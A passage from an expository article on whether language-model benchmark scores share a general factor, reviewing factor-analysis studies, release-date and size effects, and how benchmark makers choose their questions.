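Under Kaiser's rule, an analyst keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single test does. In this example, that leaves one component. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those from many random datasets that have the same numbers of models and tests. The analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random data. This guards against chance correlations, which push the first eigenvalue above 1 even when the tests are unrelated, especially if there are few models.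 Parallel analysis would also keep one component here. But an analyst who wanted to account for at least 85% of the variance would keep two, because the first captures only 70%.

The number of factors also depends on the number of tests. Suppose the tester replaces the four tests with ten in the humanities and ten in mathematics, with the same correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between them. The two largest eigenvalues become 13.2 and 3.2. Kaiser's rule now gives two components instead of one, and so would parallel analysis with 100 models, even though the models haven't changed and the first component still captures 66% of the variance.

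### One factor or three

Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. Ilić removed many of the leaderboard's 60 subtests because they were so hard that a large share of the models did no better than guessing. The remaining 22 had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another, and one factor explained 85% of the variance in their scores. One factor also explained 85% of the variance in a second dataset, which had 88 models and ten tests from an older collection called GLUE.

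Choosing the number of factors required judgement even here. Kaiser's rule and two other criteria indicated one factor for the leaderboard data, while parallel analysis indicated two. Ilić kept one because the two factors correlated at 0.80 and the second was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. That test also had the lowest loading on the general factor, 0.57, so the factor explained only about a third of the variation in its scores. This exception matters for an AI used as an adviser, because it should not repeat misconceptions to the people it advises.

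Ilić also drew 20 subtests at random, split them into two sets of ten and extracted a general factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, the models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. However, 19 of the 22 subtests came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method, as with the schoolchildren who rated one another's character. The models were not very independent either. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, point out that most models on the 2024 version of the leaderboard were adaptations of a small set of base models.

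Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion, that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". They used 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, the Stanford test suite. The tasks were more varied than Ilić's, and the average correlation was lower, at 0.56. To choose the number of factors they used the Hull method, which balances a model's fit against its simplicity, and obtained three:

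- Comprehension explained 33% of the variance. Its main tasks included summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage.
- Language modelling explained 31%. Its main tasks measured how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.
- Reasoning explained 17%. Its main tasks included mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

Burnell and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, and found correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between language modelling and reasoning. The 0.22 correlation could be due to chance. They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower language-modelling scores. An average over both kinds of task would partly hide these differences.

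Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. Its score on the Tucker–Lewis index, a common measure of fit, was 0.61, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks. That makes the grouping more credible, but the exact percentages are probably not very reliable.

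Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 and tried to exclude near-copies by removing models that seemed too similar, which left 591. Larger samples with looser filters gave very similar results. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. The three composite tests of specialist knowledge were almost interchangeable, while one elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.37 with HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations.

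They had expected a general ability with four narrower ones under it: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. That model didn't give an interpretable solution. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, though they note that it gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases, and a one-factor model scored only 0.81 on the same index of fit. Their final model had a general factor for all 12 tests, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor that only the reading and knowledge tests shared. It scored 0.98, after they also allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

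Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor is stronger in models than in people partly because benchmarks have less measurement error. Measurement error weakens correlations, and a benchmark can reduce it by including thousands of questions, since models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. They also acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a full set of human intelligence tests. None covered spatial ability, and nine of the 12 used MMLU questions.

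### Eight factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 benchmarks and reported eight factors, which they call skills. To name each factor, they gave language models descriptions of the benchmarks with the highest loadings on it, then edited the suggested names.

| Factor | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Recognising paraphrases; judging whether a film review is positive |
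| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another; questions that test for social bias |
| Long-document comprehension | Answering questions about a document; summarising news |
| Truthful instruction-following | Giving open-ended answers without repeating falsehoods |
| Specialised question answering | Medical exam questions; yes-or-no questions about a passage |
| Social and ethical judgement | Identifying toxic comments |
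| Precision and fidelity | Faithful summaries; mathematics problems |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Very hard science questions |

Questions about a supplied document, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions each load mainly on a different one of these factors. This suggests that question answering is more a format than a single skill, and that a model may rank differently on one kind of question than on another.

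The eight-factor solution passed several checks. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. But some of the factors are weak. No test had a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement, so that factor explained at most about 14% of the variation in any test's scores. The solution also described newer models less accurately. When the researchers fitted it to 48 earlier models, it reconstructed those models' scores with an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for newer models.

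Maimon and colleagues present the skill profile as an alternative to a single average, but in one of their own comparisons the plain average predicted people's votes better. They had ratings for 13 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The plain mean of the benchmark scores had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with these ratings, compared with 0.73 for the mean of the eight skill scores. The sample is tiny, and people's votes don't measure accuracy. The profile is useful for a different purpose, such as choosing between two models with similar ratings for a task that needs exact figures.

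### Models released years apart

Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is only slightly lower across categories, which is good evidence for a common factor. In its description, Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and at one point swaps the two category figures.

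But Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The range of release dates also matters. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement with other tests.

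The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a steady improvement over time accounts for a share t of the variance on each of two tests, and that models of the same age have a correlation of ρ. The correlation in the whole sample is then

r = t + (1 − t)ρ

If t is 0.6, scores on the two tests will correlate at 0.6 even if, among models of the same age, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other.

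In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed the scores of 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in the raw scores. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, it still captured 77%, and the average correlation between the five tests was 0.71. The trend over time therefore explains only part of the common factor.

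Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened as developers began to build models specialised for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer concedes that the second figure comes from too few models, only four, to confirm the change. A larger sample gives little sign of a collapse. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

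Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations in the five-benchmark data were negative after removing the first component, but this is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. The first component was close to a plain average, so what remained of each model's five scores had to add up to nearly zero. With five tests, this forces an average correlation of roughly −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's figure was −0.24. The pairs that remained positive are more interesting, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and grade-school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

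### The difference between Claude and other models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after accounting for the component they have in common. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this first, common component, which captured about half of the variance. The weights were fairly even for the main benchmarks, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

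In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness", and thinks it fits Anthropic's apparent focus on agent tasks.

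Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more orderly than they are, so these results need some caution. Even so, the second component matters in practice because knowing who made a model may help predict which tasks it suits.

### Why the counts differ

The studies in the table below all found mostly or entirely positive correlations, but they reported different numbers of factors.

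| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules, plus judgement | One |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of competing models | One general, one smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight, uncorrelated |
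| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One |

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. A factor can appear only if several tests share it. HELM had four tests of language modelling, and they formed a factor of their own. None of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used measured language modelling, so their analysis couldn't have found that factor. The 44 benchmarks in the study by Maimon and colleagues included several tests each of paraphrase, entailment and summarising, so factors shared by small groups of tests could appear, just as the second factor did when the invented example grew from four tests to twenty.

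The rest comes largely from the analysts' choices. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to explain 85% of the variance, which tends to add small factors. They then used varimax, which spreads a general factor across the others, as in the example where one large factor and one small one became two equal factors. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, so those correlations absorbed some of the general tendency. Ilić and Gignac represented the general tendency as a separate factor. Maimon and colleagues say that eight factors is a practical compromise for their set of tests, not the one correct number.

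A rough common yardstick is available for the three studies that report an average correlation. If k tests have an average correlation r̄, the first principal component must capture at least this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r̄) / k

The common component explains at least about 85% of the variation in scores in Ilić, 75% in Ilić and Gignac, and 58% in Burnell and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic", but their data also had a dominant common component. Its share was larger than the 40 to 50% that a general factor typically explains in people, although a component's share is usually somewhat higher than a factor's. The differences between the three percentages are real, and the share is higher where the tests are more alike.

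### Who outranks whom

When tests share a strong common factor, an average is a good way to estimate each model's position on it, because the parts specific to each test tend to cancel out. If every test has a squared loading of 0.7 on a single factor, the average of k tests correlates with that factor at

√(0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1)))

For ten tests, this is about 0.98. Changing the weights would barely affect the order of most models, although it could reverse two whose scores are close.

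The common factor also helps predict a model's results on tests it hasn't taken. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. They set some models aside and used the others' results to learn how the tasks were related. Their method could then predict a new model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This is strong evidence that benchmarks overlap. But the best method allowed for several abilities and did better than one that allowed for only one, so a model's overall level left out some useful information. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

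If scores are roughly bell-shaped, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 means that, for two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on another about three times in four. An average of many benchmarks should predict the higher scorer somewhat more often.

However, people usually compare a few of the best models, which differ much less in overall level than models picked at random. Suppose again that every test has a squared loading of 0.7, so that any two tests correlate at 0.7 across all models. Among models whose positions on the common factor are only half as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.37, because the strengths and weaknesses specific to each test would be as large as before. Averages are therefore more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing among the strongest.

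Models may also rank differently on unfamiliar kinds of test. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one part, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the low correlation could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check before assuming that models will rank in the usual order on a new kind of question.

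A strong common factor therefore supports using an average to rank models on tests, provided both are like those in the sample. It doesn't show how good the answers are, because the correlations and rankings would stay the same if every model scored 20 points lower on every test.

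## Whether the common factor is an ability

The common factor in benchmark scores could be a single ability that some models have more of than others, or a summary of many separate abilities that happen to improve together. The difference barely matters for ranking models on familiar kinds of test, but it matters a lot for predicting how well a model will answer a question that no benchmark resembles. If one ability produces all the scores, a model with a high average should answer that question well too. If developers taught each skill separately, they may not have taught the model the skill this question requires.

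Psychologists have argued over the same two interpretations of *g*. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates them with thermometers and economic indexes. Several cheap thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings, so a factor extracted from those readings would represent something real. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them.

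### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. The only way to improve a model is to raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

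Benchmark scores look much the same whether they correlate because of a single ability or because of how developers spend their budgets. Suppose that developers split their budgets evenly between law and physics, and that training in one subject doesn't help with the other. If differences in budget account for 70% of the variance on each test, and the rest is luck specific to the subject, the two tests will correlate at 0.7. A single ability with a squared loading of 0.7 on both tests would produce the same correlation. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor in either case, but in the first case that factor would be the developer's budget.

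The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned mainly by predicting text from the web, yet they beat programs specialised for particular language tasks. Epoch AI counts its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agent tasks did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence, though what a model learns from this material might still carry over to other tasks.

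In the contingent world, models could keep improving at almost everything as long as developers could pay for it. A high average would then show that a developer had invested in many subjects, but its model could still do much worse in a subject in which nobody had invested.

### Common factors without a common cause

In the contingent world, the budget is still a shared cause. But two theories from human psychology show that a general factor can appear without one.

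Godfrey Thomson proposed sampling theory in 1916. It holds that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that this overlap makes their scores correlate. Suppose AI models vary in 100 small, uncorrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70 = 0.7. Since this is true of every pair of tests, a single common factor will fit the scores well even though the skills are uncorrelated.

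Sampling theory seems quite plausible for language models, because a law question and a physics question both require a model to read English, follow an instruction and give its answer in the expected form. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the theory in humans on the grounds that some very narrow tests load highly on *g* and some clearly related tests correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

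The second theory, mutualism, dates from a 2006 paper by van der Maas and others. It says that abilities help each other to grow. If xᵢ is the level of ability i, its growth is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, with the sum over all j other than i

The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit Kᵢ, at a pace that depends on aᵢ. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

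xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on all the others. Suppose there are two abilities whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, and each helps the other with M = 0.3. Their final levels will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²) ≈ 0.55. With ten abilities the help can be much weaker, since M = 0.08 for every pair gives a correlation of about 0.58. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* adds that not every ability has to affect every other one, and that the effects need not run in both directions.

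Something similar could happen while a model trains, for instance if practice at programming helped it learn mathematics faster. Correlations alone can't show whether this happens, because when all the interactions are equally strong, mutualism implies exactly the same covariances between tests as a single factor with equal loadings.

### Differences between models and the inside of one model

A common factor in benchmark scores may not be an ability. Factor analysis explains why some models score higher than others, not how any one model produces its answers. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a general factor in people's scores doesn't imply a general-intelligence module in the brain. Likewise, differences in practice may explain why some people play chess better than others, but not how anyone plays it.

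If every model consisted of two programs with no shared parts, one for law and one for physics, and richer developers built better versions of both, law and physics scores would correlate strongly across models. But deleting the physics program from any one model would not change its law score.

A general ability can also exist without producing a common factor. For example, all models might contain an identical mechanism for general reasoning and differ only in how much legal and scientific text their developers trained them on. If those two amounts are unrelated across models, scores on legal and scientific questions will be unrelated too. Factor analysis will then find no general factor, although every answer depends on the general mechanism.

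### Model size

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the common factor might simply be size.

Kearns tested this with 4,395 freely available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. When Kearns fitted five factors to the scores, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then removed the part of each task score that size predicted, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, three quarters of its original value.

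Kearns nevertheless concluded that the general factor is an illusory proxy for size, which seems too strong. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the first factor does account for much less of the communal variance, 41% instead of 72%. But that model also transforms the scores in a way that stretches differences near the guessing rate and near 100%. When Kearns applied the transformation without including size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%. The drop therefore came from the transformation, and adding size made almost no difference.

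Kearns also compared ways of predicting models' scores on one task from their scores on the other 18. Each method learned from the 80% of models that scored lowest on the task and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model and 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components. This improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predicting from model size alone gave a much larger average error, 3.56, and was the least accurate method on all 19 tasks. Scores on the other tasks therefore contain a lot of information that size does not.

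Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't show that the factor is only size. If larger models acquire more general ability, size is one of the causes of that ability, and controlling for size also removes part of the ability. Kearns acknowledges that the data can't support causal claims.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the earlier method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Developers already knew that models improve predictably with compute, the amount of calculation used in training. But finding the pattern normally meant training many models of different sizes, which few researchers can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, each a set of models that share a recipe but differ in size.

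The first principal component of their benchmark scores captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the tests. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The method has two steps:

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ βᵀS + α

C is a model's training compute and S is its list of component scores. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. E is the model's error rate on a new task, and σ⁻¹ converts this rate to a scale without upper or lower limits. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family.

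Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variation. Size explained less than half of the variation in Kearns's sample, perhaps partly because that sample mixed many different recipes.

The components also predicted results on other tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. Using only small models, they also predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. This is good evidence that a few numbers can summarise a model's scores well enough to forecast new ones, but not that the model has a single ability, since programming skill was important in predicting the agent results. A bigger model might also do better because it can store more separate skills.

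### Release date

Developers of leading models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked at release dates instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu excluded models and tests with too few results, which left 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low effort. The main analyses used the 96 configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks.

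Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones, meant to resemble paid work:

- GDPval, which covers professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which covers work through typed commands
- τ³-Banking, which covers banking procedures
- τ²-Bench, in which a model uses software tools while talking to a simulated customer

Zhu wanted to know whether these four tests measure anything that the rest do not.

Parallel analysis supported a single factor. Zhu had to extract more than one to measure how dominant it was, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

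Zhu then removed the trend over time. For each benchmark j, the standardised score is

zⱼ = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼd + rⱼ

where d is the release date and rⱼ is how much better or worse a model did than its date would predict. If the general factor were nothing but a shared trend, it would largely disappear from an analysis of these leftovers. If it had nothing to do with date, its share would stay the same. The share actually fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the result missed it.

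The size of the drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one more than twice the estimate. The estimate also depends on the sample. It was 24.1 points when Zhu kept one configuration for each of 89 models, and 16.5 points for the 58 models whose training compute was known. Still, a dominant first factor remained after the adjustment. The first component also remained dominant in Krakauer's much smaller sample, though it shrank from 90% to 77%.

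Adjusting scores for release date also removes real progress. Children's scores on vocabulary and arithmetic tests both rise with age. Subtracting the effect of age shows how each child compares with others of the same age, but twelve-year-olds still know more words than six-year-olds. Newer models likewise have better training data and methods, and if these raised a single general ability year after year, the adjustment would subtract most of that rise. The adjusted scores are useful for choosing between models of the same age. They can't show how much of the common factor is due to date alone, because a later date also reflects everything developers learned in the meantime.

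### Predicting a benchmark from the others

In a second test, Zhu predicted results on each economic benchmark from results on the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu always tested the formula on configurations that had not been used to fit it. The table gives the best result for each kind of information, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and size | 46% |
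| First of three factors | 11% |
| Plain mean of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 80% |

The plain mean did very well, and far better than the first factor alone, perhaps because that factor was hard to estimate in this sample. The three factors improved on the mean by 3.7 percentage points (interval roughly 1.9 to 5.5). The gain was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was inconclusive.

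These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights. The three factors did worse than the mean on all four benchmarks with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. The tree methods fitted the data less well and had only 96 configurations to learn from, so the linear result deserves more trust. But the advantage of several factors over the mean is small and depends on the method.

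In Zhu's two tests, the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own, which suggests that one number is enough, yet several factors predict them better than one number does. These results are compatible because the first test requires a stronger pattern than the second. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, a second factor counts under parallel analysis only if its eigenvalue is above 1.57, or about 13% of the total variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, or about 8%, which is too small to count as a factor but can easily be large enough to improve a prediction by a few points.

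The extra information isn't specific to economic work either. With ridge regression, several factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the mean did. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test of whether general scores predict performance on paid work, but Zhu didn't run it.

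In the three-factor solution adjusted for date, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, loaded mainly on the same factor as the economic benchmarks (0.69). GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, loaded on a different one (0.95). This is only weak evidence that different kinds of question fall under different factors, because no rule supported three factors and the factors were strongly correlated. But the eight-factor study by Maimon and colleagues found the same pattern.

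Prediction is harder when many scores are missing. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, predicted systems' accuracy from two general factors fitted to scores on other benchmarks. This explained only 22% of the differences between systems, compared with 77% for the plain mean in Zhu's data. Zhu had a complete table of scores from one tester, while Shan and colleagues call their data sparse and their baseline weak.

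They then asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. Adding these estimates cut the squared error by 42%, so two general factors had clearly left out some knowable information. But some of the results may have been in Claude's training data. On eight benchmarks published after that training ended, its estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, while release date alone explained 35%.

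For systems released after Claude's training ended, published scores on other benchmarks were still the best guide, putting 83% of pairs in the right order. Single questions were much harder to forecast. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. A person who wants advice usually has one question, so a good forecast of a model's overall score may not help them much.

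### Whether the factor has weakened

A single underlying ability would keep benchmark scores correlated even as developers began to specialise, so a weakening of the common factor during that time would favour the contingent world. Krakauer argues that this has happened, because the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64% over three successive periods.

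The three periods contained eight, seven and four models. Four models are too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer calculates that with seven models and four benchmarks, as in the middle period, random scores give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. This would happen more often with four models. The figure for the last period could therefore reflect either a strong common factor obscured by the small sample or no common factor.

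A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better, with seven models in each of the first two periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer says that the shared trend over time can't explain this, since each period was short. But the first period lasted a year and the second about half as long, so the trend could have raised the first figure more. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on the easier tests, the differences between them shrink, which can weaken correlations even if the relationships between abilities haven't changed.

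Other parts of the same analysis give little sign of a second factor. Parallel analysis didn't support one in any of the seven samples where Krakauer could apply it. When Krakauer added models in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance across the four benchmarks. A recent change would show up slowly in that pooled figure, because the older models stay in the sample. Zhu's July 2026 snapshot is less affected by this problem, and its first principal component still captured 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. The common factor may have weakened a little since 2023, but it has not split into several factors.

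### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More correlations between finished models will not show whether the common factor is an ability, because all the explanations predict positive correlations. Researchers would have to change something and see what else changes.

The most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model further on a single subject, such as physics, and then retest them on everything. In a deep world, scores should rise on every test, most of all on those with the highest loadings. In a contingent world, only physics should improve. Under sampling theory, another test should improve to the extent that it uses the same processes as physics. Under mutualism, other scores should improve later, as better physics gradually makes other things easier to learn. The result could well be mixed, with physics training helping mathematics a good deal and law hardly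 at all. An average would then be a decent guide to subjects close to the tested ones but a poor guide to distant ones.

Testing models repeatedly during training would also help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a similar study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern and *g* theory doesn't, although the two can imply identical correlations at any single moment. Developers could run the same analysis on language models far more cheaply by testing saved copies from different stages of training.

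To separate the effects of size and training material, a developer could train one group of models of different sizes on the same text, and another group of the same size on different texts. If the common factor is mostly size, it should be strong in the first group and nearly absent in the second.

To find out what happens inside a model, researchers would have to interfere with it. Kearns suggests altering the internal circuits that researchers have linked to particular capabilities. If switching off one circuit lowered the scores on law, physics and history by similar amounts, the tests would depend on some shared mechanism. That mechanism might be general reasoning or something as basic as reading the question, so researchers would need to check that the altered model could still read.

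Outsiders can't do most of this, because they have no access to the training of the leading models. Epoch AI suggests that they could instead find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure its questions haven't leaked into training data, and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. A strong correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers don't disclose everything their models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, the unusual benchmarks that people hear about would make general ability look weaker than it is.

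## Whether the tests cover what people ask

Even if models have a single general ability, some kinds of question are harder for them than others, so it matters whether the tests resemble what people ask.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. They compare broad benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. The monster Grover walks through arbitrary rooms, such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the world outside. They say that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not solve the problem.

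One of their main examples is GLUE, the older collection of language tests that Ilić also analysed. Its creators wanted to measure general language understanding. They gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The remaining tasks all involved classifying English sentences or pairs of sentences, and they neglected negation and what speakers imply. Another example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In one version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

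A test that leaves out most questions can still be used to estimate accuracy on all of them, but only if its questions are drawn at random from a known population. For example, a tester who drew 1,000 questions at random from everything people asked a chatbot last month could estimate its accuracy on all of them to within about three percentage points. GLUE's creators had no such population to draw from and picked tasks that their colleagues found interesting.

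A test can also predict performance on things it doesn't sample, as the plain mean did in Zhu's data. Raji and colleagues conclude that current benchmarking offers no "meaningful measures of general capabilities", which therefore seems too strong for ranking models. Their conclusion is more persuasive about absolute performance. They accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks, but recommend other methods for studying broader abilities, such as analysing errors and reporting results separately for different groups of people.

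### How benchmark makers choose their questions

To find out how common such faults are beyond GLUE and ImageNet, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark was defined, built and justified.

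| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Took questions only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Took some questions from such datasets | A further 27.0% |
| Drew at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
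| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

About two in five benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

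The museum comparison makes the sampling sound worse than it is. More than half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which the authors define a set of relevant tasks and deliberately choose questions from across it. This can give good coverage, but the proportions may still differ from those in real use. The figures for definitions and evidence are less reassuring than they look, because nearly half of the definitions concerned qualities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, and the evidence of validity could be as modest as an argument that the tasks were realistic.

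In the review, two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, including some of the best known.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- Define the quality to be measured, say what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately.
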